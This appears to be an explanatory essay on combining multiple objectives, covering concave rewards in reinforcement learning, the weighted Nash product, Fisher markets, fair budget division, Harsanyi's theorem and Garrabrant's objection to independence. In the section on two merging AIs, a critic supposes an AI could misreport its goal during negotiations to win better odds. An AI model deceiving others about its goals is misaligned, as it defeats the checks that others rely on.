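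An early example comes from Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. Their best-performing function replaces a positive score X with ln(X + 1) and a negative one with 1 − e^(−X), and adds the results. An action that scores 5 on one objective and −2 on another has a plain sum of 3. Its transformed sum is 1.79 − 6.39 = −4.60, so the agent would rather do nothing. In small simulated grid worlds, the function learned faster than a threshold-based method in three of four tasks and reached the same final performance. It also coped better with changes in the scale of the objectives. Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to improve on thresholds and an earlier exponential function, so their headline results don't measure the gain over a plain sum.

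*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two algorithms for training a seven-billion-parameter language model to modify molecules for drug design. The model had to improve a molecule's deficient properties by a set margin while keeping its satisfactory ones within a set margin, and it was also supposed to preserve the molecule's core structure. One algorithm combines the property scores before comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. The other makes this comparison separately for each property and then combines the results.

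The concave rule for the first algorithm was the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the average of their logarithms. The rule for the second was a smooth version of the minimum, −log(Σ e^(−z)), where z is an answer's relative score on a property. Two answers with relative scores of (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same plain average, but the smooth minimum gives them −1.05 and −0.19, so it ranks the balanced answer higher.

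| Reward used in training | Success, first algorithm | Similarity to original | Success, second algorithm | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Plain average | 24.2% | 0.35 | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| Concave rule | 39.7% | 0.58 | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| Concave rule, rescaled scores | 48.9% | 0.59 | 47.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the plain average made the model worse than before. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model improving the easy properties in ways that worsened the others, and their training curves show some properties leaving the safe region. The concave rules reversed the damage under both algorithms.

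The researchers, however, added the rescaling only on top of the concave rules, so the results don't show how a plain average of rescaled scores would have done. They say that properties with wide ranges dominate unless rescaled, so some of the damage may have come from differences in units. The rescaling also introduces another form of diminishing returns. It passes each property through an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 at the target and flattens out beyond it, so a large surplus adds almost nothing to the score. The comparison covers a single model and relies on software predictions of most properties, and nobody has checked in a laboratory whether the molecules are any better.

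In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) judge each reply only by its weakest score. They had a language model write eight candidate replies at each point in a conversation, and a second model scored each reply for practical help and for warmth. They then trained the first model to prefer the reply whose weaker score was highest over the one whose weaker score was lowest. The weaker score rose on average from 0.37 to 0.64 on 406 held-out turns from emotional-support conversations, and from 0.583 to 0.657 in price negotiations.

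These gains don't show that maximising the minimum works better than maximising a sum, because Tu and colleagues did not train a model on the sum of the two scores. They compared their model with the one they started from, or with a version trained to imitate human replies. The same judge scored the replies in training and in testing, so the model may have partly learned what that judge rates highly.

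The advantage shrank when the starting model was already balanced. In simulated negotiations, the advantage fell from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. In full emotional-support conversations, the new model kept a clear lead over the imitation-trained one, but its weaker score averaged 0.292, lower than the 0.315 of the original model, which had none of this training. The original model's first replies were warm but offered little help, and it became more useful as the conversation went on.

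### When a plain sum is enough

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends the plain sum, pointing out that it works with any standard training algorithm. The paper also cites a result for the usual setting, in which rewards add up over time and later ones count for less. In that setting, the achievable average scores form a convex region with flat sides, so every point on the Pareto frontier maximises the sum for some choice of weights. But points between two corners can only tie with those corners for the maximum, so the result helps little if a developer wants a balance between them.

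Frontiers can also bend inward, for instance when the system can't randomise or the objectives don't add up over time. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) presents a set of resource-allocation problems for reinforcement learning, some with such frontiers, and reports that weighted sums approximate these frontiers poorly. The most robust alternative it tested was smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores an outcome mainly by the component that falls furthest short of its ideal value. The ideal values aren't known in advance here, so the method has to estimate them during training.

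A developer who wants to use a concave function must also decide whether to apply it to the system's average scores or to the scores of each answer. A system that scores (1, 0) on half its answers and (0, 1) on the other half has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which have a geometric mean of 0.5, but the geometric mean for each answer is 0. A system that always scores (0.4, 0.4) does worse on the first measure and better on the second. Gao and colleagues score single answers, which makes sense for molecules because a chemist can't use either an effective but toxic molecule or a harmless but useless one.

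*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why applying the function to the averages makes training harder. Standard methods rely on rewards adding up step by step, but a concave function of the totals can't be broken down this way. The function also biases estimates of how much a small improvement is worth. For example, suppose a score is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its average is 2, and the objective is the logarithm of that average. The value of a small improvement, per unit, is then 1/2, but an algorithm that estimates it from a single trial gets 1 or 1/3, which average 2/3. More trials per estimate reduce the bias but require more computation. The paper gives a method whose total number of trials grows only with the inverse square of the permitted error, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes roughly four times as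 many trials.

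## Rules that turn weights into guaranteed shares

### The weighted Nash product

Bargaining theorists usually multiply gains instead of adding utilities. The weighted Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, takes each component's gain over the default point, raises it to the power of the component's weight, and multiplies the results:

N = (u1 − d1)^w1 · (u2 − d2)^w2 · ... · (un − dn)^wn

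Here d1 to dn are the default utilities. The chooser considers only options that leave no component below its default and picks the one with the largest N. Nash's original version gives everyone the same weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the weighted version because an agent may believe one moral theory more than another.

In the 100-unit example, with a default of (0, 0), maximising the Nash product gives A 90 units and B 10, as does maximising a weighted sum of logarithms. Maximising the plain sum leaves A with nothing.

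The units of the components no longer affect the ranking of options. Multiplying u_B by 10 multiplies N by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, for every option. Adding a constant to u_B also adds it to B's default, so it cancels out. B's yield of ten per unit, which left A with nothing under the sum, therefore has no effect on the division here.

### Proof of the guarantee

If the chooser can use lotteries, a component with weight p gets at least a fraction p of its best possible gain. This best possible gain is measured only over options that leave no component worse off than the default.

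To prove this, let g1 to gn be the gains at the option with the largest N, and h1 to hn the gains at any other permitted option. (We can assume that every component is able to gain something, which makes all the g's positive.) Now consider a lottery that gives the second option with a small probability ε and the first option otherwise. Component i expects to gain gi + ε·(hi − gi), so the logarithm of N changes by about

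ε·[w1·(h1 − g1)/g1 + ... + wn·(hn − gn)/gn]

This can't be positive, because the first option already has the largest N. The weights sum to 1, so

w1·h1/g1 + ... + wn·hn/gn ≤ 1

Let the second option be the best one for component 1, with a gain of H1. Nobody is below the default there, so none of the other terms is negative and we can drop them. This leaves w1·H1/g1 ≤ 1, or

g1 ≥ w1·H1

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) use the same inequality with equal weights in *Fair mixing*, a study of voting rules that mix several outcomes.

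With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, these rules guarantee A at least 0.9 and B at least 0.1, whereas maximising the range-normalised sum guarantees A only 0.89 and B nothing. The difference is larger for a component with weight 0.6, which is guaranteed 0.6 under these rules but only 0.33 when the sum is maximised. No rule can guarantee every component more than its weight, because in the running example the two fractions sum to 1 when nothing is wasted.

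### What fails without the conditions

Suppose the chooser can't use lotteries and has only two options, which give A and B gains of (1, 0) and (0.001, 1). The first has a Nash product of 0 because B gains nothing. The second has a product of about 0.002, so the chooser takes it, and A gets a thousandth of its best gain despite a weight of 0.9. With lotteries, the chooser would take the first option about 90 per cent of the time, and A would expect a gain of 0.9.

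The other condition concerns options that are worse than the default for someone. Let the default be (0, 0) and the options (10, −1) and (1, 1). A prefers the first option, but it harms B. The best A can get without harming B is 5.5, from an even chance of each option. The Nash product at weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives A 90 per cent of that, or 4.95, which is less than half of the 10 it would get from the first option. If the default is already on the Pareto frontier, no component can gain without another losing, so A's guaranteed gain is zero.

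A guarantee that depends on a lottery covers only expected utility. A component with a 90 per cent chance of its best outcome still gets its worst one time in ten. When the components are linear in a resource, the Nash product ranks this lottery and a 90–10 split of the resource equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) notes that lotteries and budget shares have the same mathematics but different aims. In an election, it seems desirable to leave as little as possible to chance, whereas a fair budget should spread the money so that everyone gets something.

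### Three options and the random dictator

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), lotteries between them, and a default of (0, 0). They point out that the Nash product selects the compromise (0.7, 0.7) for any weight w on A between 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted sum does too, since the compromise scores 0.7 while (1, 0) scores w and (0, 1) scores 1 − w.

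The two rules give different results when A's weight is 0.9. The weighted sums are then 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, so maximising the weighted sum gives (1, 0) and B gets nothing. Maximising the Nash product means choosing A's favourite with probability 2/3 and the compromise with probability 1/3, which gives expected utilities of about (0.9, 0.23). A gets exactly its guaranteed fraction, and B gets more than twice its own because the compromise lowers A's utility only a little.

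If we remove the compromise, only the two opposed options are left. For this case, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the Nash solution is the random dictator, as long as the default point gives each component the worse of its two values. The random dictator is a lottery that picks one component with probability equal to its weight and then does what that component likes best. Suppose the chooser takes A's favourite with probability q. A's gain is then proportional to q and B's to 1 − q, so the chooser maximises

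q^0.9 · (1 − q)^0.1

and the best q is 0.9. With only two options, it therefore makes no difference whether one component cares enormously about the choice and the other hardly at all.

The random dictator also guarantees each component a share, for any number of options. A component with weight p gets its best value with probability p, so its expected value is at least a fraction p of the way from its worst value to its best. But the random dictator never chooses a compromise that is no component's favourite. With all three options available, it gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, while the Nash product gives B 0.23 without reducing A's value.

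### Splitting the budget, then trading

When there is a budget to divide, a simpler rule is to give each component a share in proportion to its weight and let the components trade. In the running example, A receives 90 units and B receives 10. Neither has to accept a trade, so each is guaranteed at least what its own share can buy.

The value of a guaranteed share of the budget depends on returns to scale. A tenth of the budget gives B a tenth of its maximum value under constant returns, more under diminishing returns, and less under increasing returns. For example, if B gains y²/10 from y units, 10 units give it 10, only 1 per cent of the 1,000 it would get from the whole budget of 100 units. A one-in-ten chance of the whole budget would have an expected value of 100 for B.

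Trade matters when the components can cooperate. Suppose, as before, that a joint project yields 0.8 for A and 8 for B per unit of resource. Without trade, the utilities are (90, 100). A would refuse to put the whole budget into the project, because that would give (80, 800). But they can agree to put half the budget into it and spend the rest on A, for utilities of (90, 400). They can also agree on a smaller project, down to 12.5 units, which gives (97.5, 100). Both gain from any project size between these two.

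The split doesn't determine which deal they reach. If we take the split as the default and maximise the Nash product with equal weights, because the split already reflects the original weights, the result is (93.75, 250). Reusing the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives (96.75, 130) and counts A's advantage twice. Maximising the weighted Nash product directly from (0, 0), without the split, gives (90, 400), so B receives the entire benefit of cooperating.

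*Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) solves a bargaining problem with default utilities by turning it into a market. The buyers' budgets are flexible, and in equilibrium every buyer gets more than a set minimum utility.

### Weights as money

*Robustness of Online Proportional Response in Stochastic Online Fisher Markets* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the classical version of such a market, called the Fisher market. Each buyer has a fixed budget and no other use for the money, and there is one divisible unit of each good. At equilibrium prices, every buyer spends her whole budget on the goods that give her the most value per pound, and all the goods sell.

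For example, suppose there are two goods, and A has £90 and B has £10.

| | Value to A | Value to B | Price | A buys | B buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good | 60 | 20 | £60 | all | none |
| Second good | 40 | 80 | £40 | three quarters | a quarter |

At these prices, A gets the same value per pound from either good, while B gets more value per pound from the second. A ends with a utility of 90 and B with 20. Maximising the weighted sum, with weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, would give both goods to A. The first good adds 54 to the sum if A gets it and 2 if B does, and the second adds 36 if A gets it and 8 if B does.

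Eisenberg and Gale proved in 1959 that the equilibrium of a Fisher market maximises the Nash product, where each buyer's weight is her budget and the default is that she gets nothing. They were looking for a way to pool the probabilities of racetrack bettors, according to *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (2012). According to *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024), the result holds for any budgets and for all utility functions that double when the amount of every good doubles. *Matching Markets* (2021) adds that nothing changes if we split a buyer into two with the same tastes and divide her budget between them. A component with a weight of 0.9 therefore has the same effect as two identical components with weights of 0.6 and 0.3.

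The market also gives a proof of the guarantee without calculus. All the goods together cost £100, so with £90 A can afford 90 per cent of every good. Since A buys what it likes best, it does at least as well as it would with that 90 per cent. Yang and colleagues state this property as each buyer preferring its own purchases to an equal share of everything. That version holds only when the budgets are equal, because a buyer with a tenth of the money may get only a tenth of the goods.

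Buyers can find the equilibrium without telling anyone their utilities. In a procedure called proportional response, buyers bid on the goods and receive a share of each in proportion to their bids. Each buyer then divides its money for the next round in proportion to the utility it got from each good. If A and B start by dividing their money evenly, A gets 90 per cent of both goods and B gets 10 per cent. A gets utility of 54 from the first good and 36 from the second, so it bids £54 and £36 next. B gets utility of 2 and 8, so it bids £2 and £8. The total bids are now £56 and £44, already close to the equilibrium prices. Yang and colleagues study a version in which the values of the goods vary randomly from one period to the next.

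### Fair shares for voters

Economists have also studied such guarantees for public decisions, where everyone gets the same outcome. *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2005) analyses a simple model in which each voter either likes or dislikes each outcome. A rule selects a lottery or a division of time between outcomes, and a voter's utility is the total share of the outcomes she likes. A natural minimum is a utility of 1/n for each of the n voters.

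Aziz and colleagues extend this to groups. If s voters have identical preferences, each should get at least s/n. A component with a weight of 0.9 is like nine such voters out of ten, so it should get at least 0.9. They also define two stronger conditions. Under average fair share, any group of s voters who all like the same outcome must have an average utility of at least s/n. Under core fair share, no group of s voters could take control of s/n of the lottery and use it to make some of them better off and none worse off.

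Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) compare several rules in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*. In one example, voter 1 likes projects a and b, voter 2 likes a and c, voter 3 likes a and d, and voter 4 likes b, c and d.

| Rule | Share spent on a | Utility of voters 1 to 3 | Utility of voter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
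| Conditional utilitarian | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Nash product | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 2.63 |
| Maximise the worst-off | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The conditional utilitarian rule is a variant of the random dictator for voters with several favourites. Each voter controls 1/n of the budget and spends it on the most widely liked of her favourites. Voters 1 to 3 therefore choose a, and voter 4 divides her quarter between b, c and d. Every rule except maximising the sum gives each voter at least a quarter. But voters 1 to 3 all like a, so average fair share requires an average of at least 0.75 for them, and maximising the worst-off voter's utility gives them only 0.6. Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash product always satisfies both of the stronger conditions.

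If the components are people, they may also lie about their preferences. Suppose voter 1 likes a and b, voter 2 likes only b, and voter 3 likes only c. Maximising the lowest utility gives b and c half each, so voter 1's utility is 1/2. If she pretends to like only a, each outcome gets a third, and her real utility rises to 2/3. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that no rule that treats voters and outcomes alike can be efficient, give voters no reason to lie, and guarantee each voter 1/n.

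Under the Nash product, voters can sometimes gain by lying about what they like, although such opportunities seem to be rare in small groups. Aziz and colleagues constructed a case with 860 voters, and a computer search found one with 36. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, voters can never gain by lying, but the result can sometimes be improved for one voter without hurting any other. Suppose five voters like {d}, {c, d}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, d}. The rule gives a, b, c and d shares of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Shares of 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.7 would raise the first voter's utility from 0.6 to 0.7 and leave the other voters' utilities unchanged.

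Duddy (2015) argues in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* that guaranteeing each individual a minimum still permits unfair rules. He proposes that every subgroup should have a fair chance of at least one member liking the outcome. This is compatible with the other requirements only if there are at most four voters or at most three outcomes. But the conflict depends on the kind of preferences. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) considers voters who each have an ideal budget and judge the actual budget by the item that falls proportionally furthest short of that ideal. With these preferences, the Nash product satisfies core fair share, wastes nothing, and gives neither individuals nor groups a reason to lie.

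### Minimum levels and the worst-off component

A chooser who wants to keep the weighted sum can add a hard minimum. If u_A must be at least 60 in the running example, the chooser gives A exactly 60 units and the sum falls from 100 to 94. A gets no more than its minimum, because every further unit would lower the sum.

The minimum protects A only if some option satisfies it. If the budget later falls to 50 units, no division gives A 60, and the rule can't select an option until someone relaxes a requirement. Two minimums can also conflict. In the running example, A and B can't both reach 60 per cent of their best values, although they could if there were an option like (0.7, 0.7). Minimums are always compatible if they are fractions of each component's range that sum to at most 1 and the chooser can use lotteries, because a random dictator with those fractions as its probabilities satisfies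 them all. A minimum equal to each component's weight is therefore always possible.

Maximin, which maximises the utility of the worst-off component, never has this problem, because some component is always the worst off. But its result depends on how we scale the utilities. With the original utilities, it would give A about 90.9 units, making u_A and u_B equal at about 90.9. With range normalisation, it would give each component 50 units. The range-normalised version guarantees each of n components at least 1/n of its range, because a lottery that picks each component's favourite option with probability 1/n already provides that.

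Maximin does not use weights. Aziz and colleagues show that adding a voter with the same preferences as an existing one changes nothing under this rule, so a large group with identical preferences gets no more than a single person. One way to include weights is to divide each component's normalised value by its weight and maximise the smallest ratio. This again guarantees each component at least a fraction equal to its weight, because the random dictator makes every ratio at least 1. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's three options and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the resulting normalised values are about 0.95 and 0.11.

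The Nash product can't replace maximin for someone who cares most about the worst-off. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) finds that, with n voters, the Nash product guarantees the worst-off only about 2/n of the best level they could have. If 99 voters like one outcome and the hundredth likes another, the Nash product gives the hundredth voter's outcome 1 per cent of the budget, while maximin gives it half.

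### Dependence on the default point

The Nash product guarantees a fraction of the gain over the default, so a change of default can undo the protection. Take the running example with the extra option that nobody would choose, (−900, 0). If the default point consists of each component's worst feasible value, it moves from (0, 0) to (−900, 0). The Nash product then becomes

N = (900 + x)^0.9 · (10·(100 − x))^0.1

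which is largest at x = 0. A gets none of the resource. It has still gained 900 out of a possible 1,000, so the guarantee holds to the letter. In bargaining terms, A is in a weak position because it has so much to lose if there is no agreement.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by taking the worst values along the Pareto frontier only. The useless option then has no influence, the default returns to (0, 0), and A gets 90 units again. This works only when the theorist is free to choose the default. If people would really end up at (−900, 0) without an agreement, a default of (0, 0) misdescribes their situation.

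A default can also be so favourable that the weights have no effect. If A and B would each keep half of the resource without an agreement, any other division makes one of them worse off, so A gets 50 units whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.1.

### Lower totals

Rules with guarantees usually achieve a lower sum, and sometimes a much lower one. In an example from Michorzewski and colleagues, nine voters like only the first of 82 projects, and each of the other 81 voters likes a different project. Spending everything on the first project gives a total utility of 9. If each voter must have at least 1/n of the budget, here 1/90, the other 81 projects take 90 per cent of it, and the total falls to 1.8.

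They prove that with m projects, no rule that gives everyone 1/n can guarantee more than 2/√m of the highest possible total. The Nash product and the conditional utilitarian rule come close to this limit, so their stronger protection for groups lowers the total little further in the worst case. Maximin can guarantee only 1/m of that total. Typical losses are smaller. In simulations by Aziz and colleagues with 3 to 20 voters and outcomes, the Nash product averaged between 88 and 98 per cent of the highest total, and its worst result was about 70 per cent.

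Applying the Nash product to one decision at a time can cause a further loss. Suppose one decision can give either 19 to A or 1 to B, and another can give either 1 to A or 19 to B. With equal weights, the Nash product settles each decision by a coin toss, so each component has an expected utility of 10. If the chooser treats the two as a single decision, the Nash product selects A's option in the first and B's in the second, and each component gets 19. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who give an example with this structure, regard the difference as a serious drawback, because nobody can consider all their decisions together. The plain sum with equal weights gives each component 19 either way.

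### Weights found afterwards

If the frontier is straight or bulges outward, the sliding line can be tilted to touch it last at any given point. Every point on the frontier therefore maximises some weighted sum, though at the end of a curved frontier one of the weights may have to be zero. By the inequality in the proof above, the Nash solution maximises the sum in which each component's weight is its original weight divided by its gain at that solution.

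In the running example, the Nash solution gives gains of 90 and 100, so the new weights are proportional to 0.9/90 and 0.1/100. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 10/11 for A and 1/11 for B. Every division has the same weighted sum at these weights, so someone who knew only the weights would have no reason to pick 90 units for A rather than 20.

These weights also depend on the available options. Suppose B's yield rises from 10 to 11 per unit. At weights of 10/11 and 1/11, a unit of resource adds 0.91 to the sum when spent on A and 1 when spent on B, so A gets nothing. If B's yield falls to 9 instead, B gets nothing. Maximising the Nash product gives A 90 units in both cases, because the corresponding weight on A shifts to 11/12 in the first and 9/10 in the second. To keep the guarantee, the chooser has to work out new weights whenever the options change, and so has no fixed exchange rate between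 A and B.

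## Whether sacrificing a component is a mistake

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for keeping one exchange rate in every decision, even when this leaves a component with nothing.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a group whose members rank lotteries over the same outcomes. Epstein and Segal state it with three premises in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992).

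One premise is that each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. She can rank any two lotteries. If she ranks Q between P and R, some lottery between P and R is as good for her as Q, as with the traveller's lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Her preferences also satisfy independence, so if she prefers P to Q, she prefers a 30 per cent chance of P to a 30 per cent chance of Q when the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, took a list of such axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak and treated a version of independence as the decisive axiom.

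Another premise is that the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms. The last is Pareto indifference, which means that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, apart from a constant that affects no choice. To see why, suppose the group assigns 0 to an outcome that gives its two members utilities of (0, 0), 0.9 to (1, 0) and 0.1 to (0, 1). An even chance of the last two gives each member an expected utility of 0.5, and the group's expected utility is

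0.5·0.9 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.5

If an outcome is certain to give each member 0.5, both members are indifferent between it and the lottery. The group must be indifferent too, so it must assign the outcome 0.5. The same reasoning works for other probabilities, so the group's utility is 0.9·u1 + 0.1·u2 everywhere.

These premises allow a weight to be zero or negative. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights requires a further postulate. Epstein and Segal use a stronger Pareto condition, under which the group must prefer P to Q if at least one member does and nobody prefers Q. All the weights can then be positive.

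A group that wants to favour compromises has to give up one of the premises. Suppose it can choose (0.4, 0.4) for certain or toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it maximises the expected utility of whoever turns out worse off, it takes the certain outcome, because someone always gets 0 after the coin toss. But both members prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected 0.5. If the group instead maximises the lower of the two expected utilities, it prefers the coin toss too. It then also prefers the toss to either of its possible outcomes, which violates independence.

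The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi used "social" preferences to mean one person's judgements about what is good for society, so the members never have to agree to anything. He argued separately that these judgements are impartial when the person imagines having an equal chance of being each member, with that member's tastes and circumstances. This leads to equal weights, but only if the person can compare different people's utilities.

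Philosophers disagree about how much Harsanyi's aggregation theorem achieves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with compelling arguments for adding up well-being, a step that earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken for granted. A common doubt is whether a utility function measured with lotteries also measures how well a person's life goes. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, thinks the theorem is significant but its ethical message is hard to summarise.

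The theorem is a limited defence of sacrifice because its Pareto premise applies only where the members agree. In the example of the 100 units, A and B disagree about who should get the resource, and the theorem does not settle whether the group should overrule A. It implies only that if the group sometimes overrules A, it must do so at a constant exchange rate.

### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967) raises the standard objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article. In his example, a government can give an indivisible good to the first of two identical people or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If the two have equal weight, the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, and the independence axiom implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives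 both a fair chance.

The economist Amartya Sen developed the objection in 1970, and Harsanyi replied in 1975 that independence applies to social decisions as much as to individual ones. He thought that anyone who finds the sum too inegalitarian should give up the premise that ties social welfare to individual preferences, and admit that this often puts equality ahead of people's interests. Epstein and Segal report that he also argued that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies.

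One difficulty arises if the government tosses the coin and the first person wins. It can now give her the good or toss again, which are the same two policies as before. If it preferred to toss the first time, it seems that it should prefer to toss again, and nobody will ever receive the good. The natural answer is that the second person has already had his chance. But then the value of giving the good to the first person depends on what might have happened instead, and independence excludes this if outcomes are described only by who receives the good.

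Epstein and Segal find Harsanyi's arguments cogent but still defend the coin. They keep the premises about individuals and the stronger Pareto condition, and they replace independence for the group with two other axioms. One is weaker than independence. It requires that if the group is indifferent between two options, mixing them in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as mixing them in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3. The other contradicts independence. It requires that if the group is indifferent between two options and its members disagree about them, a fair coin toss is strictly better than either. They prove that the group must then maximise a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities, one that increases with each utility and favours mixtures. An example is

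W = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + c·u1·u2

where c is positive. With equal weights and c = 1, either person receiving the good for certain gives W = 0.5, a 1/3 to 2/3 lottery gives 0.72, and a fair coin gives 0.75.

This meets Diamond's objection but guarantees nothing to a component with a small weight. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the best lottery when c = 1 gives the first person the good with probability 0.9, as a random dictator would. When c is 0.8 or less, the first person gets the good for certain and the second gets nothing. Diamond's example shows that a coin toss can be the best way to settle a tie, but it does not show that someone with a tenth of the weight should have any chance when there is no tie.

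### Two AIs that refuse to merge

The parties in the next case can refuse an agreement. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems with companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Trading requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, and merging avoids some of that work. He suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both.

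Less than two months later, Dai found a problem with this idea, using an example in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for instance, they fought a ruinous war or took half the universe each.

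Suppose a merged AI could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.95 and the staple goal with probability 0.94. Without a merger, each AI has a probability of 0.4 of winning a war, and if neither wins, both fail.

| Arrangement | Paperclips succeed | Staples succeed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Merge and maximise the sum | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Toss a coin, then pursue one goal | 0.475 | 0.47 | 0.945 |

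A merged AI that maximises the sum makes only paperclips, although the two chances of success differ by one percentage point. The staple AI can work this out in advance, so it refuses to merge. Both AIs would accept the coin toss, but the sum-maximising AI would not toss the coin, because that gives a slightly lower total. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the resulting AI is irrational by the standards of decision theory. He thought those standards were designed for individuals and might not suit an agent that represents a group.

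When the example came up again years later, one reader proposed that the AIs toss the coin before building anything. Both would hand over their power, and a coin they both trust would decide whether the new AI pursues paperclips or staples. The new AI would then be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The coin need not be fair, since each party compares its chances with what it could get otherwise. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war would accept any lottery that gives it a better chance than that.

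This solves the practical problem if the parties can bind themselves, but the decision to toss the coin still doesn't come from maximising the sum. The AIs could choose weights that make the two goals tie, about 0.497 for paperclips and 0.503 for staples. Every lottery between the goals then has the same weighted sum, as on any flat stretch of a frontier, so something else has to determine the odds. One defender of merging replied that realistic agents have more complicated preferences, so the frontier is usually curved and they rarely need a coin.

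The loser also has a reason to break the agreement once the coin has landed. One proposed safeguard is for both AIs to supervise the construction of the new AI, check its code, then transfer all their resources to it and shut down. A critic pointed out that they can check a goal only if it is written explicitly in the code, and the goal of a neural network that nobody can interpret isn't. An AI might also misreport its goal during the negotiations to get better odds.

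### Garrabrant's case against independence

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom. He ranks lotteries by a weighted geometric mean of the components' expected utilities, which amounts to the Nash product with a default of zero for every component.

In his example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will be offered an important job in California, and they are sure to move there if he is. California would be far better for Bob than either city, and about as good for Alice as Boston. They must decide now what to do if the offer doesn't come.

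Suppose that Atlanta, Boston and California have utilities of 3, 1 and 1 for Alice and 1, 4 and 10 for Bob. With equal weights, the product and the sum of the utilities rank their options as follows.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

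If there is no job in prospect, maximising the product selects Boston. With an 80 per cent chance of the California job, it selects Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob's expected utility is already high. The two plans differ only in what happens if the offer doesn't come, so this reversal violates independence. Maximising the sum selects Boston in both cases.

A traditional argument for independence is that people who violate it will pay money for nothing. A trader could let the couple choose Atlanta as their fallback, wait until the job falls through, and then charge them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't pay. They stick to the plan they made when California was still possible, and they regard Bob's good prospects at that time as part of a fair deal. He also suggests that if the offer collapsed before they had considered the alternatives, they might still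 choose the city they would have picked as a fallback.

One critic replied that the couple could satisfy independence by describing the outcomes more fully. "Atlanta after missing the job in California" would then be a different outcome from "Atlanta", and a single utility function could rank them differently. But Harsanyi's theorem also applies to outcomes described this way. If neither Alice nor Bob cares about the missed job in itself, Pareto indifference again requires a sum with fixed weights, and that sum favours Boston in both cases. Describing the outcomes more fully therefore helps only if one of them cares about the missed job in itself or the couple gives up Pareto indifference.

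Another critic argued that a couple's rule for making decisions is not a preference. The critic accepted that a group may have practical reasons to use a rule such as the Nash product, for instance because information is limited or members might otherwise lie, but said that calling it a form of rationality confuses a procedure with a preference. The critic also argued that if Bob could compensate Alice at a constant rate, they should maximise the sum and have him do so. Garrabrant agreed about compensation, but said he had deliberately chosen a decision so large that efficient compensation might be impossible. He also asked why Bob, who has conflicting desires himself, should count as having preferences if the couple does not.

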